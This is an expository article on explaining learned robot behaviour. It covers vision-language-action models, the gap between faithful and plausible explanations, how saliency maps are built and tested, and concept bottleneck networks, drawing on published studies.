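# How learning robots explain what they see and why they act, and what those explanations can and cannot show

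## What a robot that learned its behaviour can be asked to explain

Explainable robotics is the study of how people can find out what a robot sensed, why it moved as it did and what it is likely to do next. Engineers wrote the rules for older robots, so anyone with the code could look up the rule behind a movement. Many robots now learn their behaviour from data instead. A neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, turns camera images into movements, and training sets those numbers. The network contains no written rule such as "if the mug is cracked, leave it", so an engineer cannot look up why the robot's arm left a mug alone.

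Suppose someone tells a robot arm in a kitchen to put the mug on the shelf, and it picks up the bowl. A person watching can't tell whether the arm misperceived the mug, ignored the instruction, replayed a movement memorised in training, or rated the bowl the better choice.

### Sensing, deciding, moving

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors deliver camera images and readings from its own body, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, list as joint positions, speeds and forces, the position and tilt of the hand, and the state of the gripper. A policy, the learned function that turns these readings and any instruction into the next action, computes what to do. The motors do it, the scene changes, and the sensors deliver new readings. One complete run of a policy on a task, from start to success or failure, is a rollout. Zhou, Xu and colleagues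 (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the loop in two expressions. With words in place of most of the symbols, they are:

$$\text{action}_t \sim \pi(\text{observation}_t, \text{instruction})$$

$$\text{state}_{t+1} \sim P(\text{state}_t, \text{action}_t)$$

The policy π produces an action at time *t* from the current observation and the instruction. P describes how the world's next state depends on its current state and that action. The sign ~ means "is drawn from", because both steps can involve chance.

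An older, modular design divides the robot's decisions among separate programs. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a robot architecture, lists the classical ones: detection and segmentation find and outline objects in the image, grasp synthesis chooses where to place the fingers, motion planning finds a path, and a controller drives the motors along it. If a modular arm picks up the bowl instead of the mug, an engineer can check the logs of what each program passed to the next, and can quickly find the fault if the detector labelled the bowl "mug". The detector may itself be a neural network, and the reason for its mistake may remain unknown, but the engineer at least knows which part to take out and test.

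A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion adjustable numbers, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). VLAs are attractive because they can handle a wider range of scenes than modular pipelines, which tend to break when a scene departs from what their designers expected. But a VLA has no separate modules between the image and the motor command, only activations, which are unlabelled numbers the network computes internally.

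Some designs restore an intermediate step that an engineer can read. In a hierarchical vision-language-action model (VLA), one network writes a subtask such as "pick up the mug", or draws a path across the image, and a separately trained network carries it out. Other designs connect a slow network to a fast one through unlabelled numbers, so an engineer can read no more than in a single network.

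### Demonstrations and rewards

Most VLAs learn first by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, instruction and movements, and training adjusts the network until it outputs much the same movements from the same inputs. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) calls the simplest version behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as examples with the right answer attached. The amount of training data varies enormously. Kadam and Parsa list one system that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations and another, π0, that trained on about 10,000 hours. In either case, the recordings show what the demonstrator did but not why. If someone always lifts a mug by its handle because the sides are hot, the robot learns to use the handle but learns nothing about the heat.

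In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things, a numerical reward scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Walking robots often learn this way, which *VLANeXt Family* (2026) attributes to their having explicit objectives. Engineers also combine reinforcement learning with imitation. RECAP, a procedure in Kadam and Parsa's survey, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. On the hardest of its tasks, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. But a reward explains an action poorly, because the only reason available from a policy trained this way is that the action should maximise the total reward, as Sakai and Nagai (2021) point out in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*.

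### Who asks, and what they ask

People can ask a learning robot about its perception ("What did it see?"), a single decision ("Why this action?"), its whole policy ("What has it learned?") or its future failures ("When will it fail?"). The question about policy covers how the robot would behave everywhere, including in kitchens where nobody has tested it. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others. For example, someone who knows that a mug's handle influenced a grasp still does not know whether the arm can manage a glass without a handle.

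The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. A teacher who gives the demonstrations wants to know what the robot has learned so far, so they can choose the next demonstration. An engineer wants to find the fault. An operator watching the arm at work needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the arm when it will succeed and stepping in when it will fail. A bystander mostly needs to know where the arm will go next. Sakai and Nagai warn that much explainable AI produces information for experts debugging a model, and that this information may mean nothing to anyone else.

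Research has concentrated on why-questions, and some evidence suggests that this is too narrow. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done and 12.6% were about its capabilities. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, made up 6.1%, yet participants rated them the most important, at 4.01 on a five-point scale against 3.58 for why-questions. Execution details made up 23.3% of the questions from participants with little experience of robots and 15.7% of those from more experienced participants.

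These figures probably understate how often people want a robot to explain its actions. The videos came from public demonstrations, where robots rarely make mistakes, and people are more likely to ask why after a mistake, such as when a robot puts a bowl on the shelf instead of a mug.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the arm's display now shows the sentence "The mug was too close to the edge." *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which report what actually produced the action. The arm's sentence sounds plausible. To test whether it is also faithful, an engineer can move the mug to the middle of the table and run the arm again. If the arm still takes the bowl, the edge was probably not the reason. In a counterfactual test like this, the engineer changes one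 thing in the scene, the instruction or the network, and checks whether the action changes as the explanation implies. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to people, such as a printout of every activation behind the grasp.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because people act on it. They also argue that nobody can check faithfulness by inspection, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not prove they are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though by design these have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

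One proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. There is no settled way to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate step that the action did not depend on. Once the arm has lifted the bowl, for example, a second program might produce a heat map, colouring the camera image by how much each region supposedly influenced the action, or a language model might write a paragraph about what happened. Wachowiak and colleagues note that a language model without access to the robot's logs may make up its answer.

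A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the decision had to pass through, such as the subtask "pick up the bowl", which the upper network of a hierarchical robot writes before the lower network moves the robot. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that such an explanation is a claim to test like any other, even though it looks safer. They give the example of attention, the weights with which many networks combine parts of their input, which researchers took for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. In the formula Kadam and Parsa give for hierarchical systems, the lower network receives the camera image as well as the subtask, so in principle it could pick up the bowl when the subtask is "pick up the mug". Even when it does follow the subtask, the words identify the object but don't give the reason for picking it up. Similar doubts apply to a reasoning trace, the text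 some models write before they output an action.

### Why a sequence is harder than a single decision

Many of the best-known explanation methods were developed for classifiers, networks that take one image and return one label. Unlike a classifier's label, each action a robot takes helps determine what it observes next, so the cause of a mistake can lie many steps earlier.

Suppose the arm swings left early on to avoid a kettle, and its wrist camera loses sight of the mug. Two seconds later the bowl is the only graspable thing in the picture, so the arm grasps it. A heat map of that moment would highlight the bowl and might accurately show what influenced the grasp, but the owner needs to know about the kettle. Baier, Keane and colleagues make the general point in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that finding the features that influenced one action does not show how the action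 serves the longer-term objective, or how the system expects to handle its consequences. They add that the thing to explain may be the decisions, the algorithm behind them or the environment. In this example it is the environment, because a kettle was in the way.

Two features of current VLAs make this worse. They usually output several actions at once from a single observation, so the image that produced the grasp may be older than the image at the moment of grasping. Most also receive only the present observation, according to Kadam and Parsa, so their input contains no record that the robot swung left two seconds ago. Anyone who wants to trace the mistake back needs a log kept outside the network.

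### Four reasons to pick up the bowl

A useful explanation has to tell the four possible causes apart, because each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | What it means | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| It misperceived the mug | The network missed the mug, or responded to the bowl as if it were one | Better views, more varied mugs in training |
| It ignored the instruction | The scene alone determined the action | Training in which one scene goes with many instructions |
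| It replayed a memorised movement | The input triggered a familiar behaviour that does not fit the request | Training in which one instruction calls for different movements |
| It judged the bowl the better choice | Some computation compared the two and favoured the bowl | Perhaps none, if the reason was good |

Real systems show behaviour of this kind, and it is often hard to say which row it belongs in. Zhou and colleagues worked with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but kept the instruction to pick up the dressing, the arm took the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper reached for the spot where the bottle normally stood. They class both as failures of perception, though the second looks at least as much like a replayed movement.

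Two papers directly tested whether robots ignore their instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deleted the instruction from three VLAs' input on LIBERO. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for one model, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Two of the three still completed more than half their tasks without instructions, because the scene was enough to identify the task. In the group of tasks that all share one scene, none of the three succeeded more than about 10% of the time. *LangForce* (2026) found a smaller difference on 24 other tasks. A model that never received instructions, even in training, succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for its counterpart with instructions.

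*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real match to the mug and the bowl. When told to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 could carry out its familiar bowl placement instead, with a clean grasp. Across 381 rollouts with altered instructions or scenes, 69% followed a behaviour from training, 27% did or nearly did what the change required, and 4% did neither. In some rollouts, the robot switched to a trained task other than the one that normally went with the scene, which suggests the words had some effect. The arm also usually followed the target when the researchers moved it 10 cm, so it was not repeating fixed coordinates. But when they put another object in the target's usual place and moved that object, the arm followed the wrong object in all nine trials. The policy used both the words and the image but still selected the wrong behaviour.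 This makes the second and third causes harder to distinguish, and an explanation that reports only that the instruction had some influence would miss the fault.

A policy could also appear to ignore a changed instruction because it never received the new one. Chen and colleagues found that the released code for LIBERO-PRO, Zhou's benchmark, gave policies the original instruction in tests that were supposed to change it, then scored them on the new task.

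The fourth cause differs from the others because the robot may be right. Sakai and Nagai describe a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Someone drank the cold one that morning, so the robot is going to pour a warm one over ice. The user needs to know the robot's reason, and changing its behaviour would do harm. It is doubtful that a VLA that learned only by imitation ever has a reason of this sort. Reward-based training can involve estimates of which action is better, but nothing in behavioural cloning requires a network to compare the mug with the bowl. If the arm's display shows an explanation that it compared them, that claim about the network needs to be tested.

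## Heat maps of the camera image and how they are tested

When a robot arm picks up the bowl instead of the mug, people usually want to know what it saw first. The most common answer is a heat map, also called a saliency map. Engineers make these maps by computing gradients, by reading out attention weights, or by blurring parts of the image and measuring how the action changes. These methods measure different things, so they can give different maps for the same image and action.

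### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. Networks learn using gradients, so the software for computing them already exists. An engineer picks one number from the policy's output, such as the sideways speed of the hand, computes its gradient with respect to every pixel, and shows the pixels with large gradients in bright colours.

These maps often look like speckle. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this happens because the change that would affect the output most need not resemble anything that could happen in a real scene. It might be faint noise scattered across the wall and the table, which is of little use to a person.

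Grad-CAM gives smoother maps by working deeper in the network. The later layers of an image network contain a stack of small grids, and each grid has high values wherever some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these gradients into one weight for that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

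$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here *y* is the chosen output, *A^k* is grid number *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in it. When the result is stretched to the size of the photograph, it appears as a soft blob, for example over the bowl. Because all cells in a grid get the same weight, the blob can also cover places where the pattern occurs but has no effect on the output. HiResCAM, one of seven methods that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average.

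Researchers designed Grad-CAM for classifiers, where *y* is the score for a label such as "mug". A robot outputs a movement with several components, so researchers must choose which number to explain. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) studies a VLA that starts from random noise and refines it over 32 steps into a plan of 50 actions. The method adds up the squares of all the outputs over all the steps, takes the gradient of that sum, and combines it with attention weights. Using this sum limits what the gradient can detect. The movements (0.30, 0.10) and (0.30, −0.10) have the same sum of squares, 0.10, though one may lead to the mug and the other to the bowl. If an image region only switched the arm from one of these movements to the other, the sum would not change.

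### Attention weights

Most VLAs cut the camera image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. To compute an action, the network mixes these lists in proportion to its attention weights, which add up to one. To make a heat map, an engineer can average the weights each patch receives in this step, over the network's layers and the parallel sets of weights within each layer, and colour the patch by the result.

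A patch with a large weight may still have little influence. The weight is the share of the patch's numbers in the mixture, but later layers may not use those numbers. Patches also exchange information as they pass through the network, so by the last layers the numbers stored at the mug's position may describe the bowl. Something like this may have happened in the maps by Agrawal and colleagues, which highlighted corners of the image that were irrelevant to the task. They attribute this to a known tendency of such networks to store information about the whole image in uninformative patches. If so, the network did use those patches, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the corner of the table mattered.

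Readers rarely see the raw attention weights. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a comparison of robot models, describes how it produces its attention maps. After averaging, the procedure subtracts the mean map over 100 reference frames, sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest and raises it to the power 0.6. The subtraction removes whatever gets the same attention in every scene, which could well include the gripper. The power brightens faint regions, so a value one tenth of the maximum is shown at about a quarter of full brightness. These are reasonable ways to make a map legible, but they make it hard to tell whether the mug gets much more attention than its surroundings or only slightly more.

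Dark areas, where attention is low, also can't show that a robot is immune to distractors. *WorldGuide* (2026) notes that wall tiles, countertops and distant clutter receive minimal attention in its maps, and takes this to demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Testing that claim requires adding distractors and counting how often the robot still succeeds.

### Blurring a region

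Perturbation methods change the picture and run the network again. Greydanus and colleagues did this with agents that play Atari video games. They blurred a small area of the frame and computed

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

where *I* is the original image, *I′* is the blurred one, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. In their version π stands for the raw scores that the network gives to the possible joystick moves. For a robot, it can stand for the movement itself. They blurred the area because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colours of its own, and the network might respond to those. Blurring around every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs of the network per map, which is cheap for a small game-playing network and expensive for a VLA with billions of adjustable numbers.

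Suppose the kitchen arm plans the movement (0.30, 0.10), meaning 0.30 to the right and 0.10 forward. With the mug blurred, it plans (0.28, 0.10). With the edge of the table blurred, it plans (0.05, 0.10). The scores are:

$$S_{\text{mug}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.30-0.28)^2 + (0.10-0.10)^2\right] = 0.0002$$

$$S_{\text{edge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.30-0.05)^2 + (0.10-0.10)^2\right] \approx 0.031$$

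The map would show a bright table edge and an almost black mug. An engineer might guess that the mug always stood at the same distance from the edge during training, and that the arm now steers by the edge. But the squaring exaggerates the contrast in the map. Blurring the edge changed the movement 12.5 times as much as blurring the mug, but the edge's score is about 156 times as high.

The formula can also miss a cause. Suppose the arm moves right by 0.30 whenever it detects either the mug or the coaster on which the mug usually stands. Blurring only the mug leaves the coaster visible, so the movement stays at (0.30, 0.10) and *S* is zero. Blurring only the coaster also gives zero, because the mug is still visible. The map is therefore black in both places, although the movement to the right depends entirely on what is there. This dependence shows up only when both are blurred at once, which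 changes the movement to (0, 0.10) and gives an *S* of 0.045. Testing every pair of 256 regions would take 32,640 runs, and if a third cue were also enough to move the arm, triples would have to be tested. Gradients have the same weakness, because a tiny change to the mug doesn't affect the movement as long as the coaster is enough to trigger it.

Such redundancy is probably common in robots. Many have a camera on the wrist and another facing the table, so both often capture the same object.

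### Scrambling the network

By 2018 researchers had many ways to draw heat maps but little evidence that the maps reflected what a network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple check for image classifiers: replace the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and redraw the maps. A scrambled network no longer recognises anything, so a map of what influenced its answer ought to look very different. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp maps, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. It behaved much like an edge detector, tracing the outlines in a photograph largely regardless of what the network had learned. A crisp outline around the bowl in such a map may therefore show only where the bowl's edges are in the image, and not whether the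 bowl influenced the network's answer.

This check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good, because a map that changes when the network changes might still highlight the wrong regions. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied the idea to game-playing agents and blurring-based methods. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use a gentler variant, drawing maps of the same images at many points during training, so that any change in the maps must come from what the network has learned in between.

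### Editing the scene

A heat map can pass the scrambling check and still mislead, because people add their own interpretation to it. In the game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. When Greydanus and colleagues made heat maps for a strong Breakout agent, the far left of the wall stayed lit for about 70 frames. They said the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

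Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this kind of interpretation on their own agent. They used a version of Breakout in which a researcher can place every object. They took a frame whose map was bright around a tunnel and mirrored the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side. In another version they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. If the bright spot meant that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a similar spot should have appeared at the new tunnel, but neither the pattern nor its strength carried over. The first map may have been accurate about that frame, but the results did not support the general claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

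Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on heat maps, spread over 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not have been tested. For example, one paper said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show otherwise.

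They recommend writing each claim so that an experiment can contradict it. The claim should say that an object is bright on the map because the agent has learned to recognise a certain thing, and that the agent will therefore behave in a certain way. For the kitchen arm, an engineer might write that the mug's handle is bright because the arm has learned to find handles, so the hand will approach from the handle's side. The engineer can test this in a minute by turning the mug around.

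Editing the scene, for example by moving a mug by hand, has the advantage over blurring part of the picture that the result is an ordinary picture. No real camera produces a sharp picture of a table with one blurred patch in the middle, and a network's response to such a picture may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. But it is hard to change just one thing in a scene. Atrey and colleagues call interventions that change more than the experimenter meant to "fat-hand" interventions. Moving the mug away from the edge of the table, for example, also moves it closer to the bowl and changes how far the arm must reach.

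### Deleting and restoring patches

Researchers can compute deletion and insertion scores for thousands of images because, unlike scene edits, these scores don't require anyone to think of the right edit. For a deletion score, a program removes regions of the image in order, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the network's output after each removal. If the map is faithful, the output should drop sharply early on. For an insertion score, the program starts from an empty image and restores the brightest regions first, and with a faithful map the output should recover early. The score in each case is the area under the resulting curve, and removing regions in random order gives a baseline.

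The result depends heavily on how the patches are removed. Poolpol and colleagues tested their seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they painted the removed patches black, the best method had a deletion score of 0.346 (lower is better) and random removal had 0.355, so the maps looked almost worthless. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that it could not use them, the best method scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. They think the black patches made the images so unlike anything in training that the network failed whichever patches were missing. One method came first with black patches and another with white ones, and the two tied when the patches were blocked. Their network was right only 57% of the time and did not control a robot, but tests of robot maps involve the same choice of how to remove patches.

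Researchers testing a robot must also choose whether to let it act on the damaged image. Agrawal and colleagues tested both options in simulation, using a small VLA called Evo-1. In the first test, the robot always acted on the clean image, and a program recorded how much its plan would have changed with patches missing. In the second, the robot acted on the damaged image, with a new map made each time it took a new image, and they measured its success rate. They compared their gradient-weighted map with two attention-only maps and with randomly chosen regions, on the 50 tasks of the Meta-World benchmark and on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks in which earlier studies deleted or altered the instructions.

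| How the regions were chosen | Meta-World, top 10% removed | Meta-World, only top 30% kept | LIBERO, top 10% removed | LIBERO, only top 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted map | 18.8% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 37.0% |
| Attention, early layers | 35.4% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Attention, all layers | 43.6% | 9.0% | 54.2% | 17.0% |
| At random | 65.8% | 12.6% | 84.5% | 4.8% |

The figures are success rates. If a map is good, the success rate should be low when the map's top regions are removed and high when only those regions remain. Nearly all the maps beat random choice, so they carry information about what the policy uses. The exception is attention averaged over all layers, the most obvious way to draw an attention map. On Meta-World, a robot that saw only the 30% of patches this map ranked highest did worse than one that saw a random 30%.

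The gradient-weighted map was clearly the best on Meta-World, but attention from the early layers beat it on LIBERO at these levels. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the policy may use one of LIBERO's two cameras to make up for patches missing from the other's view, which would be a real case of the mug and coaster example. They tuned their own method on this kind of success rate, with different random seeds, but left the attention method at its published settings, so tuning may explain some of the lead on Meta-World.

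The two kinds of test also gave conflicting results. On Meta-World, removing 40% of the patches changed the plan by 19.0 units when they were selected using the attention map and by 18.1 when they were selected using the gradient-weighted map. The attention map also had a slightly larger effect at the other levels of removal. It was therefore more faithful by that measure, but it did much worse than the gradient-weighted map when the robot acted on what it saw. A likely explanation is that some large changes to a plan are harmless, while a small change at the moment of grasping can ruin the whole rollout.

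Some researchers test whether a map stays steady when irrelevant parts of the picture change. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) added noise to such parts and compared three kinds of map for VLAs. The steadiest kind was based on the size of the numbers inside each patch, and its maps before and after the noise had a similarity of 0.999. But the error in the robot's action was 0.011, more than five times the 0.002 for the other two. A map that stays the same while the action changes is a poor guide to the action, so steadiness alone is weak evidence that a map explains what the robot does.

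### Sensible maps, unreliable robots

People tend to trust a robot more when its heat map highlights the right object. Evidence from robot policies gives only limited support for that trust.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured where attention falls in two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA, during long tasks in LIBERO. In both, roughly 60% of the attention went to the robot and the objects of the task. Attention also moved sensibly over time. For example, when the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, attention shifted from the stove to the pot. But in π0.5, the most attended patch was outside the robot and the task's objects more than a third of the time.

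The researchers then hid parts of the image. Replacing the target object with background cut π0.5's success by an average of 76 percentage points. Removing the target cut OpenVLA's success by 48 points, and removing the robot cut it by 69. Masking the background lowered average success in every model they tested. A policy can therefore give most of its attention to the right objects and still depend on the background. It can also fail to follow the instruction, since replacing the name of the target object often failed to redirect these models.

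*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the least robust of three policies had the most sensible-looking maps. In the simulated task, two robot arms open a box and hand over a hammer. One policy used only the current images and joint readings, and its maps highlighted parts that people would consider important, such as the handle of the box. The other two also used recent observations, and their maps often highlighted things that seemed trivial. When the researchers changed the textures of the table, floor and walls, the first policy succeeded 5% of the time and the other two 20% and 58%, each using the training method that worked best for it.

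This comparison is weak because the policy with the sensible maps was also the worst in familiar surroundings, where it succeeded 46% of the time against 89% for the best policy, and because the claim about its maps rests on a few examples from a single task. The comparison shows that a sensible map doesn't guarantee that a policy will cope with a new tablecloth, but not that policies with sensible maps tend to be fragile.

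Clean heat maps can also be a poor guide to how well a policy will perform. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of condensing an image before a policy uses it. One of them, which keeps the position of each visual pattern and discards its strength, gave the cleanest maps on three short tasks and also the highest success rate, 90% against 71% to 81% for the others. On a harder task, hanging up a tool using low-resolution images, it came last with 4.7%, against 7.3% to 8.7%. All four nearly always failed there, so their order means little, but the clean maps on the easier tasks gave no indication that the method would do so badly on this one.

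### What a faithful map leaves out

Suppose the kitchen arm's map passes every test, and the bowl is brightest in it. The owner learns that the bowl influenced the movement, which was already fairly clear because the arm picked it up. But the map would look the same whether the arm had misperceived the mug, ignored the instruction, replayed a memorised movement or judged the bowl the better choice, because it shows a location and not what the network took the object there to be. Networks that must first detect named concepts are one attempt to supply that information.

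A map also doesn't show the direction of the influence. *S* is a sum of squares, so it has the same value whether blurring an object makes the arm swing towards that spot or away from it. So a kettle that is bright on the map could be something to grasp or something to avoid.

Dark regions are at least as hard to interpret. If the mug is dark, the network may have failed to detect it, detected it but not used it, or had another cue that made it unnecessary. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the ghosts were dark on its maps. The maps did not show why, but the researchers found a probable reason in the game's rewards. The agent lost no points when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to learn about ghosts.

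Some of what drives an action isn't in the current image. In Pong, a strong agent's map showed its own paddle and almost nothing of the approaching ball, because the ball's path was predictable and the agent had a memory of earlier frames. Blurring the latest frame doesn't change that memory. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's values by 1% to see when the memory mattered, and the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The same problem arises inside a VLA. When Grant, Zhao and Wang (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026) injected activations recorded on one task, the robot repeated that task's movement in front of a different scene.

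Robots also have joint sensors. In one task that Zhuang and colleagues studied, a robot picks up a square nut and fits it over a peg. When the arm lifted the nut, the bright area moved away from the nut, and during the insertion the front camera's map highlighted neither the nut nor the peg. The researchers think that the joint readings, the wrist camera and earlier images supplied the information the robot needed. Agrawal and colleagues extend their maps to joint readings and to the words of the instruction. In one Meta-World run, "faucet" was the most influential word at the start and "clockwise" later. But they ran their removal tests only on the images, so the maps of words and joints remain unchecked.

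### Finding cues that should not matter

People who defend heat maps mostly accept these limits. They argue that a map can suggest what to test and is especially good at exposing a robot's reliance on something irrelevant, such as the background. Success rates alone often hide this reliance.

Imitation learning is prone to this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings from that car can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it may never brake. The network relies on the light as if it were a reason to brake, when it is a result of braking. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by drawing the expert's previous action on the screen.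 Networks trained with this extra information played worse than those trained without it.

Greydanus and colleagues had already built a similar trap to test whether maps would reveal it. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would choose, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same place. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In the maps, the difference between the groups was clear in all three games.

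They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. The improvement is large, but the students always saw the plain videos first, and even with maps four in ten chose wrongly or could not tell. The flaw was also easy to recognise, because no one expects a row of dots at the top of the screen to matter. A kitchen robot might have learned to lift its arm whenever the wrist camera shows closed fingers, whether or not they hold a mug. Most people would find its map reassuring because it would highlight the gripper.

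Some evidence suggests that maps contain usable information even when they look odd. Zhuang and colleagues trained policies on images blended with unrelated photographs, and used each policy's own map to decide which pixels to protect from the blending. Protecting the bright pixels should not help if the maps are meaningless, but it did. With new backgrounds or added distractors, success in simulation fell on average 14 percentage points below the normal level, compared with 24 points when the blending was uniform. On a real arm the shortfall was 5 points instead of 18, although each of these two figures comes from small sets of 20 trials.

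A single heat map covers one action, but engineers usually care about the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats explaining an action and explaining a policy as separate goals that need separate methods. Beylier and colleagues try to use maps of single actions to study whole policies. They add up the brightness over each object, average the totals over many images, and compare the results between policies trained in different ways. The method also works for senses, such as vision or joint position, instead of objects. In simulated people with muscles and joints, it exposed policies that relied too much on a redundant sense. The researchers repeat their main results with several kinds of map, and they also test behaviour because they accept that the totals alone can't establish what a policy uses.

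A test of that kind would take a few minutes for the arm with the bright table edge. The engineer could stick a strip of dark tape across the table to make a false edge, leave the mug and the bowl where they are, and see whether the hand shifts with the tape.

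## Decisions forced through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a change to a network's design meant to show what the network took an object to be, which a heat map doesn't show. Engineers list concepts, which are human-named features of a situation such as "mug in view" or "gripper closed". They then build the network so that it must first score every concept and then choose its output using only those scores. The scores therefore serve as a built-in explanation of the output.

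### Scoring the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and tried it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The network has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first part, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of concept scores *ĉ*. The second part, *f*, turns the scores into the answer *ŷ*. For the X-rays, the scores stood for ten clinical features such as bone spurs, and the answer was the severity of the arthritis. Someone has to label the training images with the concepts. Training pushes each unit in the middle layer, which is a single number, to match the label for its concept.

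The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.418 grades with a bottleneck and 0.441 without one. On the birds, with 112 attributes and 200 species, the bottleneck network misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%.

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can overwrite the bone spur score and let the second part recompute the grade. This is a counterfactual test inside the network, and it works because the image affects the grade only through the concept scores. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a network that outputs concept scores alongside its answer, where overwriting a score doesn't change the answer because the answer isn't computed from it.

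They also warn that edits to the concept scores mean little when those scores are often wrong, and that an edit shows what the network's prediction depends on, not what causes the patient's disease. For example, swelling might help a network predict arthritis without causing it.

### Examples instead of names

Prototype networks base decisions on examples rather than on the named features a bottleneck uses. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) built one called PW-Net, which wraps around a trained agent and makes its actions depend on how closely the current situation resembles a few examples people picked. In their user study, PW-Net led to better calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods.

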